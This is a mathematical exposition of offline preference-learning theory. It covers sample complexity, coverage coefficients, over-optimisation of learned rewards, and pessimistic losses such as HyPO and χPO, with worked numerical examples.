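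Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this switch. For a gap of $\epsilon'$, some preference problems require on the order of $\min(1/(\beta\epsilon'), 1/\epsilon'^2)$ comparisons, multiplied by the log of the covering number. Liu's result for known rewards had the same two regimes. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) locates the switch almost exactly for a simpler problem, in which the learner observes noisy rewards for a finite set of prompts and responses. The gap shrinks like $M/(\beta n)$ if $n$ is above $M/\beta^2$, and like $\sqrt{M/n}$ otherwise, where $M$ is the number of prompts times the number of responses times the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. The paper also proves lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors.

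If $M$ is 1,000 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the switch comes at about 100,000 samples, where both formulas give a gap of 0.1. At a million samples, the fast formula gives 0.01 and the slow one 0.03. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 moves the switch to 10 million samples.

The fast bound also requires the data to cover more policies, because the variance may be evaluated at any policy between the fitted and the optimal one. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, remove this requirement by subtracting a margin of uncertainty from every estimated reward. With high probability, every reward is then underestimated. Moving from the optimal policy towards the fitted one shifts probability to the responses whose rewards are underestimated least, so the mean squared error is largest under the optimal policy, and the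 data need to cover only that policy. In simulations with two responses, the gap fell roughly like $1/n$, as predicted. The method needs explicit reward estimates and their uncertainties, neither of which plain DPO provides.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that plain maximum likelihood can also achieve the $1/n$ rate. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for any such reward changes each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so the reference covers every such policy to within that factor. If the policy class consists of these optimal policies, minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as their method.

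The exponential makes the guarantee useless for small $\beta$. With data from the reference policy, the theorem requires $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$ comparisons, multiplied by $\log(N/\delta)$ for $N$ candidate reward functions and divided by the target gap. The leading factor is about 120 at $\beta = 1$, 1,800 at $\beta = 0.5$, and 80 billion at $\beta = 0.1$, a common DPO setting. Wu and colleagues ran simulations at $\beta = 1$, with six possible responses and comparisons collected during learning, and found that the plain method does about as well as more elaborate ones. These simulations provide little evidence about the smaller values that developers often use.

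The fast rate holds for either direction of the penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves it for the divergence of the reference from the policy, and the slow rate again applies when the penalty is weak.

### The squared loss

The factor $e^R$ comes from the logistic shape of the loss, so another loss might avoid it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar, Guo and colleagues proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), uses a squared loss instead:

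$$\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - 1\big)^2.$$

For a pair that the first response wins with probability $p$, the expected loss is $(\hat d - (2p-1))^2$ plus a constant, so the minimum is at $\hat d = 2p-1$ and the excess loss equals the squared error. The factor relating the two, previously $8e^R$, is now 1 for any range. Unlike the logistic loss, the squared loss has a finite target even when the labels never conflict. If C beats A in every comparison, the target difference is 1.

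The disadvantage is that the target is no longer the reward difference. In the example, the targets are 0.76 for C against A, and 0.46 for both C against B and B against A. No policy can meet all three, because the differences for C against B and B against A must sum to the difference for C against A, and 0.46 + 0.46 is 0.92, not 0.76. If both responses in each pair come from the reference, the best-fitting policy gives each response an implicit reward equal to twice its average win rate against the reference, up to a common shift. At $\beta = 1$, this policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and its gap from the optimal policy is 0.12.

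Much of that gap comes from scale, because the targets are only about half the reward differences when those differences are small. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.46, which leaves a gap of 0.012 under the original objective. This policy is better than the one at the start of the example, but more data won't bring its gap to zero.

### A theorem for general losses

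Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, extend the argument to a family of losses that includes both DPO's and IPO's. The loss must be proper, meaning that its minimum on repeated comparisons of one pair reveals the win rate. Its expected value must also curve upwards around the optimum, with a curvature of at least $c$. Any policy with excess loss $\epsilon$ then satisfies

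$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c},$$

where $R$ now limits the difference in log-ratios before multiplication by $\beta$. The target $\pi^*$ is the policy that minimises the chosen loss on every pair, and the theorem assumes that one exists in the class. For the logistic loss and Bradley-Terry judges, it is the optimal regularised policy. For the squared loss and the same judges, the example shows that it may not exist.

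The first term is missing its coverage coefficient, since the lemma behind it gives $\sqrt{2C\epsilon/c}$. The slip is harmless because the proof needs neither square root. Let $\Delta$ be the fitted policy's log-probability of a response minus the target policy's. The divergence is $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta] + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^\Delta]$, which does not change when a constant is added to $\Delta$. Expanding the exponential produces a term $+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]$ that cancels the first one. Agarwal and colleagues bound these two terms separately, but cancelling them leaves only the last term of the theorem.

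The regularised gap is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$, and the divergence in this theorem takes the two policies in the opposite order. It averages over the responses that the target policy produces, so the data need to cover only those. However, it gives little weight to bad responses that only the fitted policy produces. Suppose the fitted policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the target gives a probability of $10^{-12}$. The theorem's divergence is then about 0.01, while the one in the regularised gap is 0.22. In the running example the two are nearly equal, at 0.018 and 0.019.

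A small KL divergence between the learned policy and the optimal policy, in either direction, guarantees that the learned policy's expected reward is nearly optimal. For example, if rewards span a range of 2 and the divergence is 0.01, Pinsker's inequality implies that the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most 0.14.

The theorem does not cover length normalisation, so the averaged loss in *Olmo 3* has no guarantee of this kind.

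### The summarisation experiment

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the two losses experimentally. They started with a 770-million-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on human summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on comparisons of summaries. They tried each loss with log-ratios to the reference and with plain log-probabilities, and chose $\beta$ from 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At regular intervals, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the model's summaries with those of the starting model for quality and conciseness.

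Both versions of the logistic loss improved quickly, peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared loss improved at a similar rate at first and then stayed stable. Using the reference consistently helped with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, leaving it out was slightly better early on and clearly worse after about 5,000 steps, but by then both versions were producing bad summaries.

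At the end of training, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the quantities in the theorem. These are the values for the versions with a reference:

| | Logistic loss (DPO) | Squared loss (IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average difference in log-ratios | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Reported curvature | 0.00066 | 2.0 |
| Curvature in the theorem's units | 0.0000066 | 0.5 |

The reported curvatures are not in the units that the theorem uses. The sigmoid's slope at 0.1 × 73.2 = 7.32 is 0.00066, so this is the curvature per unit of implicit reward, after multiplication by $\beta$. The theorem measures differences in log-ratios without $\beta$, so each curvature needs a further factor of $\beta^2$, which gives the last row. The squared loss then has about 76,000 times the curvature of the logistic loss, not 3,000 times. (The paper's text also gives the squared loss a general constant of ½, but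 the second derivative of a square is 2.)

With these values, the last term of the theorem is about 110 times $C\epsilon$ for the squared loss and $5 \times 10^{36}$ times $C\epsilon$ for the logistic loss, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the logistic run. Both figures are too favourable, because the theorem requires the largest difference but Agarwal and colleagues used the average over the last batch.

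They take the results as confirmation that higher curvature leads to better policies. The results are consistent with that, but there is a simpler explanation. The range and the curvature result from training and are not fixed properties of the two losses. The logistic loss reached a difference of 73 because each pair has one label and the loss has no finite minimum on a single label. An implicit reward difference of 7.3 means a predicted 99.9% chance that the preferred summary wins. If the policy were equally confident about new pairs on which judges split 75 to 25, its excess loss on them would be 1.27, which is far from small.

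The collapse may therefore be ordinary overfitting, in which the loss falls on the training labels but not on new ones. The squared loss would prevent much of this because its target is finite. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the excess loss on held-out pairs, or training with a logistic loss that caps the implicit differences. Agarwal and colleagues report neither, and they tested only one small model on one task. Their experiment is good evidence that the squared loss holds up better under long training, but weaker evidence about whether the logistic loss is worse when training stops at the right time.

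## How much of the response space the data must cover

Every bound so far grows with the coverage coefficient $C$. In the running example, $C$ was only 2.65 because the reference policy generated the data and produces even its rarest response, response C, a fifth of the time. Real preference data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so a good fit on them may be weak evidence about the rest.

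### A response that never appears

Suppose the comparisons come from another model that answers only A or B. The reference policy still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. With unlimited comparisons, the loss fixes the difference in implicit reward between B and A at 1, so the fitted policy must answer B 1.63 times as often as A. The loss doesn't restrict the probability of C, so a policy that never answers C and one that almost always does can both have zero excess loss.

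The harm depends on C's true reward, which these data cannot reveal. Since all these policies split the remaining probability between A and B correctly, the regularised gap depends only on how often they answer C:

| Probability of C | Gap if C's reward is 2 | Gap if C's reward is −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 0.20, as in the reference | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 0.53 | 0 | 2.95 |
| Almost 1 | 0.64 | 6.9 |

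In the worst case, the policy has an expected reward of −5 and a divergence of 1.61 from the reference, so its objective value is −6.61, compared with an optimum of 0.28.

The loss is the same in every row, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. If the policy is a table with one logit per response, updates on A and B leave C's probability at about 0.20. In a network, those updates can also change C's probability, which must rise if the probabilities of A and B both fall.

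### Measuring coverage

Write $\mu$ for the distribution that generated the responses in the data. The strictest coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the worst-case ratio, and a milder one is the average ratio:

$$C_\infty(\pi) = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}, \qquad C_1(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right].$$

When the reference policy generates the data, the optimal policy in the original example has a worst-case ratio of 2.65 and an average ratio of 1.75. For a policy that always answers C, both ratios are 5.

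The average ratio is enough to carry an error bound from the data to the policy. For any error $g$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[|g|] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|g|\right] \le \sqrt{C_1(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g^2]}.$$

Huang and colleagues use this coefficient, which equals the chi-squared divergence from the data distribution up to a constant scale and shift and can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a policy matches the reference except that it gives 1% of its probability to a response the reference produces once in a million draws. The worst-case ratio is 10,000 and the average ratio is 101, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. A mild KL penalty therefore does little to keep a policy to responses the data cover.

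Both ratios treat responses as unrelated, but training a network on one response also changes its estimates for similar ones. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that accounts for this. For each reward function in the class, they divide its average error in the reward difference between the policy's responses and a baseline's by its root-mean-square error in the reward difference on the compared pairs. The coefficient is the largest of these quotients. When the baseline responses come from the data distribution, the coefficient never exceeds the square root of the worst-case ratio, and it can be much smaller.

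When rewards are linear in known features, the coefficient is based on average features. Suppose A, B and C have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the data again contains only comparisons between A and B. Both ratios are infinite for the optimal policy because C never appears in the data. But the feature-based coefficient is 0.85, because the average feature value is 1.35 under the optimal policy and 0.5 in the data, and compared responses always differ by 1. Comparing A with B shows how much one unit of the feature adds to the reward, and therefore what the reward of C is.

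This works only if the features determine the reward. If C's true reward is −5, the same fit still gives C a probability of 0.53, and the gap is 2.95. No comparison of A with B can reveal this mistake.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated both situations. In the first, they gave 100 responses 16 shared features and generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. In the second, they treated 500 responses as unrelated and covered half of them. DPO then raised the average probability of the uncovered responses, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were any good. (Their small worked example of successful extrapolation has its two reward weights the wrong way round. As printed, the unseen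 response that DPO is meant to favour is the worst of the three.)

### Covering one policy or every policy

A single-policy guarantee requires the data to cover only one good comparison policy, such as the optimal one, while an all-policy guarantee requires the data to cover every policy in the class. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee. The reason is in the earlier decomposition, which bounds the gap by the average reward error under the optimal policy minus the average error under the fitted policy. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the data, but the fitted policy is trained on it, so it tends to favour responses whose rewards it overestimates.

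For example, suppose A and B each have a true reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference gives C a probability of only 0.001. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy is almost identical to the reference, so data from the reference cover it almost perfectly, with a worst-case ratio of 1.0006. Among 1,000 sampled pairs, about two compare C with something else. C loses each of these comparisons with probability 0.73, but in roughly one dataset in ten it appears and wins all of them. The loss then has no finite minimiser, and as training pushes the loss towards its lower limit, the policy approaches one that always answers C, which has a gap of 7.9.

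The policy that always answers C has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, and the all-policy coefficient takes such policies into account. Collecting more comparisons eventually solves the problem, but the number needed grows with the coverage coefficient. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons offline DPO needs, proportional to a coverage coefficient divided by the square of the target error. Pessimistic losses avoid the dependence on badly covered policies by lowering the estimated value of responses with few comparisons, such as C.

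### Global coverage and online sampling

Song and colleagues asked whether the two-stage method, which samples from the policy during reinforcement learning, needs less coverage than DPO. Their global coverage condition requires every policy's worst-case ratio to the reference to be at most $C_{\text{glo}}$. They prove that this condition is sufficient for DPO. If the implicit rewards have mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference's responses, the regularised gap is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

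They prove that it is also necessary, using a counterexample with three responses, the third of which the reference never produces. The true rewards are set at a level where the normaliser is 1, and the implicit rewards of the first two responses are both too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Each of their probabilities is then too small by a factor of $e^{\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the third response gets the remaining probability, which is 63% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Because the reference never produces this response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. The comparisons don't reveal the error because it is the same for both responses in the data.

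Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO. Both results show that a policy can fit the data well and still be arbitrarily bad. They do not show that training would find such a policy.

The analysis of the two-stage method assumes that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimised policy's average score, minus the divergence penalty, must be at least the reference's average score, so its divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. The reference therefore needs to cover only the policies within that divergence, a condition called local coverage. The gap is then of order $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{loc}}$ is the largest ratio among those policies.

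This separates the two methods clearly when some responses have a reference probability of exactly zero, but much less so for language models. At least one of the $10^{1000}$ possible 200-token responses counted earlier must have a reference probability of $10^{-1000}$ or less, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{1000}$ if the class contains every policy. $C_{\text{loc}}$ is hardly better, because with $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the allowed divergence is 20, which lets a policy give that response a probability of almost 1%.

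If the scores are limited, it follows directly that the optimised policy cannot make any response more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. For these values that factor is about 485 million, which is still large but far below $10^{1000}$. So the two-stage method's advantage in this theory comes mainly from its bounded rewards. DPO would have the same advantage if its implicit rewards stayed within the same limits on all responses. Song and colleagues make the related point that DPO would need only local coverage if one could exclude every policy too far from the reference.

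### HyPO

In practice, a developer cannot go through the policy class and remove the distant policies. Song and colleagues instead add a penalty to the DPO loss in their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, the training program computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons, samples fresh responses from the current policy, and uses their log-ratios to estimate the gradient of the penalty. This requires no labels for the fresh responses and no reward model.

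They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of two sizes and three random seeds each. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The lower divergence is unsurprising, since HyPO penalises it directly. HyPO's win rates were also higher, but the improvement for the smaller model is uncertain because its standard deviation was about 2.5 percentage points for each method. HyPO's win rates were still below those of PPO. When both methods were trained for five epochs, HyPO's policy drifted less from the reference.

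They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before this training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

In the running example, if the data compare only A with B and $\lambda$ is very small, HyPO picks the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the data. This policy gives C a probability of 0.22, so the penalty rules out a policy that always answers C. But the penalty only keeps the policy close to the reference and does not specifically discourage responses missing from the data. C gets an implicit reward equal to the average for the policy's other answers. If C's true reward is −5, the gap is 0.99, slightly worse than the untrained reference's 0.98.

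### Whole trajectories and single steps

Zhan and colleagues' method is cautious in this sense. It finds the reward function that makes the comparisons most likely, then keeps every reward function that makes them nearly as likely. Under each of these reward functions, a policy has some advantage in expected reward over a baseline distribution. The method chooses the policy whose smallest advantage is largest. It must subtract the baseline's reward because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

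The guarantee depends on how well the data cover a single comparison policy. If the developer uses the responses in the data as the baseline, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least nearly as good as the policy that generated them. The final optimisation is computationally hard, so Zhan and colleagues suggest that in practice a penalty replace the restriction on reward functions.

They also showed how much harder it is to learn from comparisons of whole trajectories than from rewards for single steps. Offline reinforcement learning usually measures coverage per step. It divides how often the policy visits a state and takes an action there by how often the data do, and uses the largest such ratio. If the state records only how many steps have passed, and the data choose "left" or "right" with equal probability, a policy that always chooses "left" has a per-step ratio of 2. After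 200 steps, its ratio for the whole trajectory is $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$.

Per-step coverage is sometimes useless for learning from comparisons. In a simplified version of their example, the data contain only the two-step trajectories "left, right" and "right, left", so each action appears at each step. Either "left" earns 1 point at each step and "right" earns nothing, or the reverse. Both trajectories earn 1 point either way, so judges split evenly, and no number of comparisons can show which action is better. A learner who saw the reward at every step could tell immediately.

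Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that per-step coverage is sufficient if the data come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Let $f(\tau)$ be the sum of the reward errors along a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps, and let $C_{\text{step}}$ be the per-step coefficient. Then, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|f(\tau)|\big] \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{H^3\,C_{\text{step}}(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]}.$$

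Errors at different steps can cancel in the data but add up under another policy. If the data come from a Markov policy, though, many different beginnings lead to the same state and are followed by the same possible endings. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if they vary little across the beginnings and little across the endings. In the two-step example, a Markov policy that sometimes chooses each action would also produce "left, left" and "right, right", and comparing those would reveal the errors. The hard case therefore depends on a correlation between steps that such data would not have.

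Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that with one noisy score per trajectory and constant per-step coverage, the number of trajectories needed for a sub-optimality of $\epsilon$ grows like $H^4/\epsilon^2$. The known lower bound with rewards at every step is of order $H^3/\epsilon^2$. Their guarantee for comparisons has the same leading dependence on $H$ and coverage, apart from constants that depend on the preference model and the range of total rewards. However, the number of trajectories needed can grow like $2^H$, even with good per-step coverage, if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds.

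For ordinary language models, the per-step and trajectory coefficients coincide. The state includes every earlier token, so only one response leads to any given final state, and the ratio at the last token is the ratio for the whole response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, and their improved bound for DPO helps instead in settings such as robotics, where many trajectories pass through the same state. In text, small changes to token probabilities multiply over the response, so if a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the reference does, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

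### Low average error and high regret

A learned reward can also score very well on test data despite poor coverage. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) describe an "error-regret mismatch", in which a learned reward has a low average error on the data but optimising it yields a policy far worse than the best one. They prove that, for suitable data distributions, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic distributions still allow a mismatch.

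Suppose one bad response has a reward of 0 and appears once in a million draws, while every other response has a reward of 1. A reward model that gives the bad response a score of 2 and scores everything else correctly has an average error of 0.000002. A policy that maximises the score always gives the bad response. An average error below one in a million would rule this out, because the bad response could not score highest. But a test set of 10,000 responses has only a 1% chance of containing the bad response.

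KL regularisation fixes this particular case if $\beta$ is large enough. The regularised policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{1/\beta}$. It gives the bad response about 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$.

A fixed $\beta$ does not give general protection, because a small average error still allows a large error on a rare response. With an average error of 0.001, a model can overrate a one-in-a-million response by 1,000. Giving that response 1% of the probability would then raise the estimated reward by about 10, with a divergence of only 0.08. Fluri and colleagues prove that mismatches of this kind persist under regularisation when the reference gives bad responses a low enough probability.

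The repair therefore depends on how fast errors grow as responses become rarer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, the optimal policy under a weak enough KL penalty can achieve arbitrarily high true reward. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high estimated reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they did not test DPO's implicit rewards.

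### What a developer can measure

The held-out loss is a poor check on coverage because the held-out pairs usually come from the same distribution as the training pairs and omit the same responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using this loss to decide when to stop training. Better checks use responses sampled from the fitted policy.

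The check that needs the least compute is to sample new responses from the trained model and compute the log-ratio of each one's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. The average log-ratio estimates the KL divergence, and the responses with the highest log-ratios are worth reading because training has raised their probabilities by the largest factors. The spread of the log-ratios is a better guide than a direct estimate of the average ratio, since a few very large ratios can dominate that average and a small sample may miss them.

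The average ratio to the reference is at least the exponential of the average log-ratio. Song and colleagues' larger DPO model had an average log-ratio of 69, so its average ratio was at least $10^{30}$, and HyPO's was at least $10^{21}$. Even if the reference had generated the data, a bound based on these ratios would guarantee nothing for either model, yet both produced usable summaries. Generalisation between similar responses must explain much of their success. Log-ratios are therefore more useful for comparing training runs than for deciding whether one run is safe.

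For public datasets, distance from the reference may be the wrong quantity to measure. Barla and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, so a developer cannot compute a response's probability under the distribution that generated the data. A developer can instead estimate the ratio of the policy's probability to the data distribution's by training a classifier to distinguish equal numbers of responses from each. If the classifier gives odds of 20 to 1 that a response came from the policy, the policy is about 20 times as likely to produce it. When the classifier is almost always right, the exact ratios are unreliable, but the lack of overlap is still a warning. A developer can also compare average embeddings (numerical summaries of the text), as in the feature-based coefficient, though this may miss anything the embeddings leave out,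 such as factual accuracy.

Fresh labels provide the most direct evidence. The developer samples pairs from the fitted policy, asks judges to compare them, and checks whether the implicit rewards predict the results. Comparing the policy's responses with the reference's shows whether training has improved them overall. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. Large failures can be detected with far fewer. If C has a reward of −5 and the fitted policy always answers C, it will lose to A more than 99% of the time, so a dozen labels would reveal the problem.

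These labels measure errors on responses the fitted policy produces, but the gap also depends on responses the optimal policy would produce. If C is the best response but is missing from the old data, and the fitted policy never produces it, the fresh samples won't contain it either and the gap of 0.75 will go undetected. Xiong and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide enough coverage for the most capable models. To find the missing responses, the developer has to sample more widely, for example from a stronger model or from a policy trained to explore.

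## Changing the loss when the data cover little

A developer who cannot collect more comparisons can still change how training treats responses that the data hardly cover. The usual principle is pessimism, which means valuing each response near the low end of the range of values consistent with the data. In the earlier example, a rare bad response won its few comparisons by luck, and DPO moved towards always giving it. Under a pessimistic loss, a few wins have little effect, and the response stays rare until more comparisons support it. The drawback is that a rarely sampled response may be the best one, and a pessimistic policy will hardly use it.

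### Why the KL penalty is too weak

The KL penalty already restrains the policy, but only loosely. If rewards span a range $R$, the optimal regularised policy can make a response up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 22,000 times.

Huang and colleagues show the danger with an example of four responses and $n$ comparisons. A safe response has a reward of ½ and a probability of ½ under the reference. Two rare responses have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the developer knows these two rewards but not which response has which. A poor response, with a reward of 0, has the remaining probability.

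In about 14% of datasets, neither rare response appears. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, so fitting may select the wrong one. If it does, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the resulting KL-regularised policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and the safe response 4% of the time, down from 50%.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The average ratio $C_1(\pi)$, which measures how well the reference's responses cover a policy, suggests a better penalty. If the fitted reward differences have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ on pairs from the reference, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most about $\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$. A penalty on $C_1$ is therefore largest where the reward estimates are least reliable. Since $C_1$ is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, Huang and colleagues penalise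 that divergence. Their method, χPO, uses the mixed objective

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

The loss follows much as it did for DPO. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The two divergences together are the reference's average of $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, so $r - \beta f'(z)$ must be the same for every response to a prompt. The derivative $f'(z)$ is $z + \log z$, which gives

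$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi(z) + c(x), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The unknown $c(x)$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, just as the normaliser did. With $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the ratios of the winner and the loser, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(z_w) - \beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big),$$

where the clip keeps the difference between $-2R$ and $2R$. In code, this changes DPO by about one line.

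The derivation needs the KL term even though the chi-squared penalty is stronger. With the chi-squared divergence alone, $f'(z)$ would be $z - 1$, which stays finite as $z$ falls to 0. The optimal policy could then give some responses a probability of exactly zero, making it impossible to infer from the policy how bad they are. The logarithm from the KL term prevents this because it tends to minus infinity as $z$ falls to 0. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any positive weight on the KL term up to 1.

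The new link function $\phi$ greatly lowers the limit on ratios. The probabilities sum to 1, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, where $\phi$ is at most 1. For any other response, $\phi$ therefore cannot exceed $1 + R/\beta$. Any ratio above 1 is smaller than its $\phi$, so it is also below $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 11 instead of 22,000. In the four-response example with the same wrong guess and $\beta = 0.05$, the worthless response gets a probability of 0.5% and the safe one more than 99%.

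This limit also applies to the total probability of any set of responses. If the reference policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the optimal χPO policy at $\beta = 0.1$ cannot solve it in more than 11%, however clearly the data favour correct solutions. The limit does not grow with response length, so for a response of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 11 corresponds to an average rise of only 0.0024 in each token's log-probability.

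In the earlier example, the chosen response has a log-ratio of 3 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −2. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives an implicit reward difference of 0.5 and a predicted win rate of 62%. Under χPO, the values of $\phi$ are 23.1 and −1.9, so the implicit reward difference is 2.5 and the predicted win rate is 92%. The χPO loss therefore pushes this pair apart much less. If rewards span a range of 1, the difference exceeds the clipping threshold and the pair contributes no gradient.

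#### The guarantee and the choice of beta

The main theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference, that the policy class contains the optimum of the mixed objective, and that no implicit reward difference exceeds some $V$. With high probability, and up to constants, the fitted policy then satisfies, for every comparison policy $\pi$,

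$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C_1(\pi)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \beta\,C_1(\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2}{\beta}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} = V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the error in the estimated value of the comparison policy, and $\beta C_1(\pi)$ is the bias from penalising that policy. The remaining term bounds how much the fitted policy can lose by favouring overrated responses.

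The fitted policy's own coverage, $C_1(\hat\pi)$, does not appear in the bound. In the proof, the policy's value can be overestimated by up to $\sqrt{C_1(\hat\pi)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$, but the penalty subtracts roughly $\beta C_1(\hat\pi)$, so the difference never exceeds $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2/(4\beta)$, however badly the data cover the policy. DPO's penalty cannot cancel the error in this way, because the KL divergence can be tiny even when $C_1$ is in the hundreds.

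The best $\beta$ is $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}/\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}$, which depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. A developer who doesn't know the coverage can set $\beta$ to $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ instead. Suppose $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is 0.01, and ignore constants in the bound. For a well-covered policy with a coefficient of 4, the bound is 0.06 with the best $\beta$ and 0.07 with $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$. For a coefficient of 100, the bound rises from 0.30 with the best $\beta$ to 1.11 with $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the best $\beta$ from the data.

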